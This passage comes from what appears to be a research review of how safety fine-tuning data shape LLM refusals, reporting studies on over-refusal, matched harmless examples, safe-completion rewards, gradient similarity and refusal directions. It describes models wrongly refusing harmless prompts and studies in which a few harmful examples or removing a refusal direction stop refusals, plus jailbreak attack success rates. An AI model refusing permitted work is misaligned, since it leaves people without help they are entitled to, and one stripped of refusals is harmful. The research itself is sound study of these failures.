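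Differences in style do cause over-refusal if they depend on the subject of the prompt. Kim and Kim started with the reasons-only data and added a stock refusal to the responses whose prompts contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. They did this separately for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per word.

Llama's compliance with harmless prompts containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72% when the stock refusals were paired with that word, but stayed between 88% and 90% when they were paired with any of the others. The result for "money" is less clear. Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the refusals were paired with that word, but also fell to 42% when they were paired with any other. A fairer test compares each model's compliance on the word paired with its stock refusals with the average for the four models whose refusals were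 paired with other words. Compliance was lower than that average in all 20 combinations of model and word, by 11 percentage points on average.

A merged dataset could easily contain this pattern by accident. Suppose one source supplies most of the examples about drugs and opens every refusal with the same apology, while refusals from the other sources give reasons. A model trained on the mixture may then refuse harmless questions about medicines more often than other harmless questions. Checking for wrong labels would not reveal the problem, because every label would be correct.

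### The choice of harmless examples

Lu and colleagues found over-refusal after training on correct labels. Harmless examples with answers can counteract it, but some work better than others.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) created matching harmless examples by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For instance, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They call what remains a refusal trigger, because a model may learn to refuse it along with the harmful part.

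In the first test, they trained a version of Llama 3 from which other developers had removed the safety training. After training on refusals alone, the model refused all of these harmless rewrites, up from 4%. It also refused 96% of loose paraphrases that had lost most of the original details. When harmless examples with answers had 80% of the weight in the loss, these rates fell to 71% and 45%.

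They then compared two sets of harmless examples, each combined with the same refusals. One set had about 22,000 instructions from Alpaca, a general collection, and the other had 248 matched examples.

| Share of prompts | Before training | With about 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| school mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
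| database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| difficult OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| harmful SorryBench prompts not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples led to far fewer wrongful refusals and somewhat more harmful compliance. A Qwen model showed the same pattern. The paper's text describes wrongful refusals with matched examples as less frequent than before training, but its table shows they were more frequent on all five sets of harmless prompts for this Llama model.

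Xue and colleagues' results for the general examples look unusually bad. Kim and Kim's Llama model, trained on stock refusals with reasons and four Alpaca examples per refusal, still solved 57% of problems from the same mathematics collection. Something else about Xue and colleagues' training, such as the weight given to refusals, may therefore have made the general examples look less useful than they are. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own replies, produced a smaller difference between general and matched examples. With general examples, the model refused none of the mathematics problems and 2.1% of the database questions, but it still refused 98.5% of the difficult OR-Bench prompts, compared with 57.1% with matched examples. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently and can include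 replies that apologise but then answer.

Comparing versions of the matched examples is more informative, because the versions differ in how closely they resemble the harmful prompts. The trained model refused 21.1% of ordinary questions with the original matches, 54.6% when each match could omit one detail, and 60.3% when it could omit any number. Omitting one detail removed nearly all the advantage over Alpaca. Harmful compliance on SorryBench fell from 8.0% with the original matches to 3.5% with one omission allowed and 4.2% with any number. The effect on refusals is large for a small edit, and Xue and colleagues report no repeated runs to rule out chance.

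If close matches are this valuable, they complicate the search for errors. An audit that flags prompts treated differently from their neighbours, like the one by Zhu and colleagues, could flag the request to open a filing cabinet legally because similar prompts have refusals. Deleting that example would remove one of the few that teach the model to tell safe requests from similar harmful ones.

### The share of general data

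Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the amount of general data in safety fine-tuning for a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Every training set had the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests. General examples made up between 10% and 60% of the total, or roughly 200 to 2,700 examples.

| General data | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
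|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 (100%) | 11 (32.4%) |
| 30% | 16 (100%) | 5 (14.7%) |
| 40% | 15 (93.8%) | 3 (8.8%) |
| 50% | 14 (87.5%) | 2 (5.9%) |
| 60% | 15 (93.8%) | 4 (11.8%) |

The fall from 11 wrongful refusals to two is probably real. The rise at 60% is only two prompts, and Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that it may be chance. They ran each mixture only once and recommend 40%, but the results from 30% to 60% differ too little to identify a best value. Training length also varied with the share of general data, because each run lasted three epochs and the larger mixtures took more steps.

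The team had found the effect by accident. In an earlier version, they increased the number of harmful prompts used to generate refusals from 50 to 465 but kept 200 general examples. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Restoring the share of general data reduced over-refusal to 23.5%, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. Over-refusal fell to 11.8% after the team raised the number of helpful answers from 145 to 280, partly by repeating examples about such crises. Each over-refusal rate comes from a single run tested on 34 prompts, but the results agree with Xue and colleagues' finding that a few borderline examples can reduce over-refusal when a large general set does not.

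Some developers now combine the two approaches. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts for reinforcement learning, and takes 10% of the harmless ones from the borderline prompts in OR-Bench. A developer who trains on benchmark prompts has to keep those prompts out of the final test.

### Grading the answer instead of the prompt

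All these methods still require a decision about whether to refuse each prompt, and for borderline prompts that decision is often arbitrary. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

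Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is called safe-completion training. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A reasoning model writes these replies with the written safety policy in front of it, and a judge model removes unsafe ones. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

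$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here s is a safety score between 0 and 1 for how well the reply follows the policy, and h is a helpfulness score on the same scale. A reply can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose the possible replies to a borderline request are a detailed dangerous answer (h = 0.9, s = 0), a bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) and a safe overview (h = 0.6, s = 1). The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview.

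This could remove many contradictory labels, because nobody has to mark a borderline prompt as "refuse" or "comply". The model could give the same safe overview for both pyrotechnics prompts and would receive similar rewards. Disagreement about the policy would also affect training less. Two annotators who disagree about whether to refuse a prompt produce opposite training targets, but if two graders score the same reply 0.4 and 0.6 for safety, the rewards differ by only 0.2h.

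The graders still have to decide how much detail is too much, and an inconsistent grader would give inconsistent rewards. The model must also still judge intent, because the policy tells it to refuse when a user states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The fine-tuning data can also be contradictory if similar prompts get different kinds of reply. Yuan and colleagues did not measure whether their method made the training data more consistent, so that benefit is an inference from the method's design.

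A matched experiment tested the resulting behaviour in two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. One model learned from refusal training and the other from safe completions. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' replies to 2,000 real prompts about illegal activity.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
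|---|---|---|
| replies rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% |
| comparisons in which the reply was more helpful | 30% | 53% |

The reviewers rated 33% fewer replies as clearly unsafe after safe-completion training. In OpenAI's automatic grading on about 9,000 prompts, safety was better on borderline requests and about the same on plainly harmless or malicious ones, with one small regression on malicious requests about illegal activity. Unsafe replies to malicious requests were generally less severe.

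The automatic helpfulness scores favour the new method partly by definition, because a bare refusal gets 1 on the four-point scale and a refusal with useful alternatives can get 3. A model that has learned to offer alternatives will therefore score higher even if it answers no more requests. The human preference is better evidence of a real gain, but it measures which reply people found more helpful, not how often each model wrongly refused a harmless prompt. OpenAI also relaxed its policy on illegal activity to allow general information it had previously told models to withhold, which may account for some of the improvement.

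## Measurements inside models

One training example can change a model's responses to many prompts because every response depends on the same parameters. Which responses change depends on which prompts the model treats as similar to the example. Researchers have measured this similarity using gradients and internal activations, almost always in small open-weight models.

### How one example affects other prompts

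Suppose a model takes one training step on a prompt x with the target response y. The step moves the parameters θ in the direction that makes y more likely, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. If the step is small, the log-probability of another response y′ to another prompt x′ changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x'),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big\rangle$$

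The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds the products. It is positive if the two responses need similar changes to the parameters, zero if the changes are unrelated and negative if they conflict.

A two-parameter model is enough to show the effect. Its refusal score is w₁ if the prompt contains an alarming word, plus w₂ if the intent is harmful, and the logistic function converts this score into a probability of refusing. Both weights start at zero, so the model refuses every prompt half the time. For "How do I kill a person?", the gradient of the log-probability of refusing is (0.5, 0.5). With a learning rate of 0.4, training on one refusal of this prompt raises both weights to 0.2, while training on one harmful answer lowers both to −0.2.

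| Prompt | Alarming word | Harmful intent | Refusal probability after one refusal | Refusal probability after one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a person? | yes | yes | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| How do I kill a Python process? | yes | no | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| How do I get into my neighbour's email? | no | yes | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| How do I bake bread? | no | no | 50.0% | 50.0% |

For the Python question, the gradient is (0.5, 0), so the formula predicts that the log-probability will change by 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 0.1 after one refusal. The actual change is 0.095. The same refusal usefully makes the model more likely to refuse the request about the neighbour's email, but it also makes an unhelpful refusal of the Python question more likely.

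In their paper on contrastive refinement, Lu and colleagues identify three factors that determine how training on one prompt changes a model's response to another: how far the model's prediction is from the training target, how similar the two prompts' gradients are, and what the model currently predicts for the second prompt. The first factor explains why, if a model already refuses well, training it on one harmful answer affects similar prompts far more than training it on one more refusal.

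### Why harmless lookalikes move toward refusal

Lu and colleagues tracked gradient similarity during safety fine-tuning for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary instructions. To keep the calculation manageable, they considered only the first token of the response. The harmful prompts and the lookalikes had very similar gradients, and the similarity hardly changed during training. Training on refusals of harmful prompts therefore kept raising the probability of refusing the lookalikes. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probability of refusing even ordinary instructions was about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

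In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients for harmful prompts with refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat resembled one another and lay mostly in a few directions. To test whether the repeated wording of refusals caused this, they compared three groups of 200 examples. The table shows how much of the gradients' total squared length lies in the ten main directions, before and after subtracting each group's average gradient.

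| Training examples | Share in ten directions | Share after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| harmful prompts with refusals | 78% | 59% |
| harmless prompts with the same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| the same harmless prompts with answers | 29% | 24% |

Shared refusal text explains part of the concentration, but the harmful prompts add to it. The middle row is, in effect, a set of wrongful refusals. Their gradients are more alike than those of correct answers to the same prompts, so a few wrongful refusals on different subjects may reinforce each other. Chen and colleagues did not measure the gradients of harmful answers, which may be less concentrated because answers vary more in wording than refusals do.

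Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows how correct refusals can cause over-refusal. For a harmless lookalike, they define the refusal margin m as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the correct answer. Applying the inner-product formula to both responses shows that a step on the harmful prompts changes the margin by

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(A + R)$$

Here A measures how much better the average harmful-prompt gradient matches the gradient for refusing the lookalike than the gradient for answering it, in the few main directions. R is the same comparison in all the other directions. According to the proposition, if A is larger than the absolute value of R, a small enough step makes the model favour refusing the lookalike more than before, even though no label is wrong.

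They tested the condition on 200 lookalikes held out of training, using three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It held for 70.3% to 83.7% of the lookalikes, depending on the model and the stage of training. But in the median case, A was only 1.16 to 1.25 times the size of R. Chen and colleagues expect R to be small because the main directions contain most of the average harmful-prompt gradient, but these ratios suggest that it is not. The predicted changes in margin also correlated only weakly with the changes after a real step (rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.37). The account therefore describes a tendency across many prompts but does not reliably predict the change for any single prompt.

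Correct answers in the training data can also have a stronger effect than refusals. Chen and colleagues' training set had 200 refusals of harmful prompts, 200 ordinary instructions with answers and 100 lookalikes with answers. Standard fine-tuning on this set lowered the average refusal margin on new lookalikes in all three models, for example from 0.215 to −0.093 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The refusals presumably still made the models more likely to refuse the new lookalikes, but the answered lookalikes had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

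### Changing the gradients

Correlations between gradients and refusals don't prove that the gradients cause over-refusal, so both teams also changed the training. Chen and colleagues removed the part of each lookalike's gradient that lay in the ten main refusal directions. This made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer about two percentage points more of the lookalikes, averaged over five benchmarks, and left safety nearly unchanged.

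That method changes the lookalikes' gradients, although according to the proposition the harmful prompts' gradients cause the problem. Halving the weight of the harmful prompts tests this explanation more directly. Doing so also raised compliance with lookalikes by about two points on average, but the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench fell from 96% to 86%. Both methods raised compliance only modestly, perhaps because the training set already contained answered lookalikes.

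Lu and colleagues found a larger effect by reducing the similarity before the usual safety fine-tuning, in a stage called contrastive refinement. They used 250 harmless lookalikes and 500 harmful prompts without any responses. A contrastive loss acted on the activations at a middle layer (the numbers the model computes there for each token), pushing the two groups apart and pulling prompts of the same kind together. Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the similarity of two prompts' activations limits the similarity of their gradients.

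The table compares this method with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with adding lookalikes to the fine-tuning data. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, which was not used in training.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered: ordinary | Lookalikes added | Contrastive stage first | Harmful prompts resisted: ordinary | Lookalikes added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
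| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Gradient similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes fell substantially after the contrastive stage, as it should if similarity contributes to over-refusal. This is good evidence for that explanation, but the stage changed other things too. For example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%.

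### How far the first-order account reaches

The inner-product formula describes a single small step, so it remains useful over a whole training run only if gradient similarities stay fairly stable. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested for this stability on 14 language tasks and found that it often holds when the task is to fill in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the similarities change as larger language models are fine-tuned, but their directional structure stays very stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can move from its first-order approximation. Even stable similarities can give poor predictions for individual prompts, as Chen and colleagues' weak correlations show.

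Both safety studies also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Chen and colleagues applied it to only about a third of the layers. Gradients across all of a model's parameters could be more or less similar to each other than those the studies measured. Neither study measured gradients in a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

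### Refusal in the first few tokens

Gradient similarity helps explain which prompts an example affects. Other measurements concern which part of the response matters most. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, a weakness known as shallow alignment. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, found the same pattern when they gave two Llama 3 models 800 prompts designed to get around their safety training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 478 of 480 refusals began within the first five tokens, as did 441 of 443 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

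They trace this to the training data, where refusals almost always come at the start of the response, so the model gets little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. To test this, they placed the beginning of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point, before each refusal. The model learned to produce the refusal but not the harmful text before it. They also trained the model to say "sorry" at every position in a harmful answer. On average, six kinds of attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way, compared with 70.6% after ordinary safety fine-tuning. Average helpfulness barely changed. Adding only the harmful beginnings, as Qi and colleagues had proposed, did not protect well against some attacks, including those that hide the request in computer code.

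The opening tokens also change when training data contain harmful answers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning reduced the probability of a refusal opening from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. This may be why a wrong example can do damage even if it only starts to comply, like the HH-RLHF response about a senator's address. The same reasoning fits the finding that a fixed opening in refusals makes over-refusal worse.

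### One refusal direction or several

Refusals of very different requests also seem to share an internal mechanism. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal depends largely on a single direction, or fixed pattern of change, in a model's activations. As *Minionese* (2026) summarises the result, removing the direction stops models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect on behaviour.

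Later work kept the idea of a shared mechanism but revised the claim that it has only one direction. *Minionese* describes two of these revisions, both from 2025. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that cones of directions can control refusal. A cone contains every combination of several basic directions with non-negative weights. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A model can therefore still recognise a request as harmful when an attack has stopped it from refusing.

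*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal, including those for safety reasons and those for lack of ability. Each type has its own direction in the model's activations, and the directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing activations along any of the 11 directions produces a similar trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of internal features that all the types share, while other features affect the style of each refusal.

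A shared core would help explain why errors on one topic can affect others. If an example about fraud weakens features that the model also uses to refuse requests about weapons, the model could refuse both kinds of request less reliably. Arditi and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that training has this effect, because it changed activations directly.

### Ten harmful examples

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) measured how these features change during training. They used LoRA to fine-tune five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on ten harmful examples. Afterwards, the models complied with between 67.5% and 79% of harmful requests on three benchmarks. Because the training data contained only those ten examples, the result does not show that ten wrong answers among thousands of correct refusals would have the same effect.

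Before training, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri located a cone of refusal directions in each model. They then tracked how strongly harmful prompts activated those directions and how far the cone moved, which they call drift. In Llama-3.1-8B, activation weakened and drift increased as harmful compliance rose. The models may still have recognised harm, since Llama's replies after training scored between 0.885 and 0.892 out of 1 for awareness that a request was harmful, even though the model refused only 25% to 31% of the requests. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' distinction between recognising harm and refusing.

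To test whether the movement causes the loss of refusal, they added a penalty for changing activations along the refusal directions. The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B at different penalty strengths. Alignment measures how closely activations for harmful prompts follow the original refusal directions. It was 0.91 before training.

| Penalty strength | Alignment | Drift | Harmful compliance | Task score |
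|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 17% | 0.776 |
| 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.749 |

The 41% without a penalty is well below the 69% to 75% for the same model after LoRA training on ten harmful examples, so these figures probably come from a different run. The penalty reduces movement along the refusal directions by design, so it is more informative that harmful compliance also fell, while the task score hardly changed until the penalty was strong. A better test would apply an equally strong penalty to randomly chosen directions. If that protected refusal just as well, the benefit would not depend on choosing the refusal directions.

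*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a reverse test that writes the original model's refusal direction back into the weights of a fine-tuned model. If refusal returned without further training, that would support the view that fine-tuning had weakened this direction.

Training on harmless data can also weaken refusal. After Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, it complied with 34% to 39% of harmful requests, and training on medical questions had almost the same effect. Developers therefore can't conclude from weakened refusal that the training data contain wrong labels.

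### Similarity between safety data and later data

Some harmless data weaken refusal more than others. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether the damage depends on how closely the later data resemble the original safety data. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B on either 1,000 or 5,000 examples, choosing those whose activations were most or least similar to those of the later data. They then fine-tuned each model on the later data and measured how harmful its responses were. Before this fine-tuning, harmfulness scores were about 7% with 5,000 safety examples and 21% to 22% with 1,000.

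| Later training data | 5,000 similar safety examples | 5,000 dissimilar | 1,000 similar | 1,000 dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary requests for lists | 74.3% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| 100 harmful answers | 67.0% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| general instructions (Alpaca) | 44.7% | 39.7% | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| conversation summaries | 39.0% | 35.7% | 55.0% | 47.7% |

Similar safety data gave weaker protection in seven of the eight comparisons, but most of the differences were small. The largest reported difference, 10.33 points, came from a version of the Alpaca experiment with extra safety examples in the later data. Chance may also matter, since the score after Alpaca training was 56.3% with 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples, higher than with either the similar or the dissimilar set.

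The first row is the most surprising because a hundred ordinary requests for lists did at least as much damage as a hundred harmful answers. Hsiung and colleagues had picked the requests for their similarity to one another, and a check for wrong labels would not have removed them. The inner-product formula allows for this, because an example's effect depends on its gradient, not on whether a person would call it harmful. But Hsiung and colleagues compared activations, so their experiment doesn't show whether the lists' gradients opposed those of refusals.

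## Comparisons of small curated and large safety datasets

Small sets of selected examples often make a model nearly as safe as sets ten or fifty times larger. A common explanation is that quality matters more than quantity. If so, errors may make the large sets less effective, but few of these experiments test this, because the selected examples also differ from the rest in difficulty, variety and number. The best argument for large sets is coverage, since a small set can easily lack whole topics, languages and ways of disguising a harmful request.

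### A few hundred safety examples

The idea that a small dataset can be enough goes back to LIMA, a 2023 project in which Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 curated examples. The model performed strongly, and *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites LIMA as evidence that quality matters more than quantity.

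Bianchi and colleagues found something similar for safety in the same year. Without safety data, their Llama model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Its harmfulness score began to fall with only 100 safety demonstrations, while its scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed. With larger numbers of demonstrations, the model over-refused, possibly because the training set had too few harmless prompts with alarming words. Bianchi and colleagues drew every safety set from the same pool, so their results show the effect of quantity when quality stays about the same.

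### Selected and random examples in equal numbers

The fairest test of selection compares the selected examples with a random sample of the same size. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) ran this test by adding 50 to 1,000 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' pool to 20,000 general ones. They trained Llama 2 7B on the mix and measured how often it gave unsafe responses to disguised harmful requests. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

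| Safety examples added | Unsafe responses, random examples | Unsafe responses, selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection helped at every size, but more data helped more. By interpolation, 150 selected examples did as well as about 200 random ones, and 350 random examples beat 250 selected ones. From 350 examples upwards, the margins of error overlap. (The paper's abstract describes its best small set as 0.05% additional data, but 100 examples added to 20,000 is 0.5%.)

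Selecting examples equally from each category of harm lowered the rate at 150 examples from 27.4% to 23.4%, and keeping only refusals of harmful requests lowered it further, to 20.4%. The second step removed some errors, because the pool contains wrongful refusals. In one of them, the response to a request for research on the laws about store robberies in Kentucky begins "No, robbery is illegal". But the step also removed correct answers to harmless requests, so the further drop does not measure the effect of removing errors alone.

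Li and colleagues found a larger effect with a different method. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. One feature might respond to financial fraud and another to biological weapons. They kept the features that were active more often on safety prompts than on general ones, then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new features per word. A model trained on 1,200 examples chosen this way from TRIDENT-Core, a public set of 26,000, gave unsafe responses to an average of 8.9% of harmful prompts across six tests, compared with 13.1% for a model trained on 1,200 random examples.

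Variety may not explain the gap. When Li and colleagues chose 1,200 examples to cover as few features as possible, the average was 13.2%, almost the same as with random choice. The gap also depends on how lightly the model is trained. Li and colleagues picked the training settings for this test partly because those settings bring out differences between datasets. In another of their experiments, with a learning rate ten times higher, 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Core gave an average of 3.1%, which leaves little room for selection to help.

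### 700 examples against 40,000

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high through most of the thinking, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a drop they call the refusal cliff.

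They then scored 40,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak by the size of the drop, and trained only on the 700 with the largest drops. The table compares this method with filtering by keyword rules and by a judge model, using the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response from two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, 8B model | JailbreakBench, 7B model | WildJailbreak, 8B model | WildJailbreak, 7B model |
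|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| all 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 21,566 (keyword rules) | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 5,616 (judge model) | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 (largest drop) | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the improvement but left an average rate of 5.0%, about three times the 1.6% for the full set. The comparison did not include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it cannot show how much the selection contributed. A model that already represents a refusal during its thinking may need few examples of any kind to act on it. Yin and colleagues do not report over-refusal for these models.

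Li and colleagues did include random subsets, and their results show why that control matters. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model on three large sets, using both the full set and 2,400 random examples from it each time. The last row is LIS ("Less is Safer"), their own curated set. Harmful compliance is averaged over six tests and over-refusal over five.

| Training data | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen, harmful compliance | Qwen, over-refusal |
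|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 3.9% | 37.4% |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |
| LIS, curated 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |

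For both TRIDENT sets, training on a random tenth of the data worked almost as well as training on all of it. A curated subset that matches the full set is therefore only weak evidence that the curation helped. Size mattered more for WildJailbreak, at least for the Llama model, which complied with far fewer harmful prompts after training on the full set.

### Harmless examples in a curated set

LIS gave the best overall balance, but neither model was safer with it than with TRIDENT. Its advantage over TRIDENT is lower over-refusal, probably because half of LIS consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. TRIDENT has no such examples. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on 2,400 examples from the harmful half's source alone, harmful compliance was 2.1% but over-refusal was 56.5%. With 2,400 harmless lookalikes alone, the rates were 27.4% and 18.1%,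 respectively. This agrees with the earlier finding that a few well-matched harmless examples can reduce over-refusal more than thousands of general ones. Comparing LIS with a mixture of random TRIDENT examples and random lookalikes would have shown how much the selection added.

WildJailbreak does include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so it is a better comparison for LIS. Here the result depends heavily on FalseReject, a benchmark whose method inspired the design of LIS. On FalseReject, the Llama model refused 10.5% of harmless prompts after training on LIS and 48.7% after training on all of WildJailbreak. But on XSTest, it refused 34.8% after training on LIS and 6.4% after training on WildJailbreak. Without FalseReject, the Llama model's average over-refusal is lower with WildJailbreak, though the Qwen model's is still lower with LIS. Li and colleagues also left out the general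 instructions that WildJailbreak's creators mix with it.

Curated data can still contain errors. A professional annotator checked 200 of the harmless lookalikes in LIS and rejected 9% of them because they either were harmful or carried no risk. That rate is within the range audits found in much larger datasets.

### When extra data do harm

Preference pairs provide better evidence that unsuitable examples can make a model less safe. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, in which many pairs compare two unsafe responses. They used either up to 63,094 of the original pairs or up to 5,406 pairs filtered to include one safe and one unsafe response. They tested the model on harmful requests with added instructions meant to suppress refusals. Before DPO, the model complied with 34.9% of these requests.

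| Pairs | Approximate number of updates | Harmful compliance, original pairs | Harmful compliance, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (5,406 filtered) | 40 | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 19.8% | |
| 20,000 | 160 | 16.3% | |
| 40,000 | 310 | 12.2% | |
| 63,094 | 490 | 9.9% | |

More pairs helped in both columns, but part of the improvement came from extra training. Every run lasted two epochs, so larger sets took more updates (the counts here are calculated from the batch size of 256). Guan and colleagues note that they did not hold compute equal. The two runs in each row had about the same amount of training, so comparing them is fairer. With 2,000 pairs, filtering roughly halved harmful compliance, to a level the original data reached only with 40,000 pairs.

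The last filtered result is the most informative because the filtered pairs are a subset of the original ones. Training on all 63,094 pairs also included two passes over the 5,406 filtered pairs, but the resulting model complied with 9.9% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% for the model trained on the filtered pairs alone. The other 57,688 pairs therefore seem to have undone part of the filtered pairs' effect. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap is much larger than the variation between repeated runs at 100 and 200 pairs, where the standard deviation was at most 1.2 percentage points.

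Filtering also gave better results in the same comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on all the original pairs, the model complied with 12.5% of requests under the same attack and 2.9% under a role-play attack. With the filtered pairs, both rates were zero and over-refusal was about the same (8.8% against 9.2%). On the small Qwen model, though, training on the filtered pairs raised over-refusal from 47.6% to 69.2%, so some of that model's apparent safety may be a general reluctance to answer. Guan and colleagues don't report its over-refusal rate after training on the original pairs.

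The audits showed that a pair of unsafe responses can be correctly labelled. The filter mainly improved how well the data suited their purpose.

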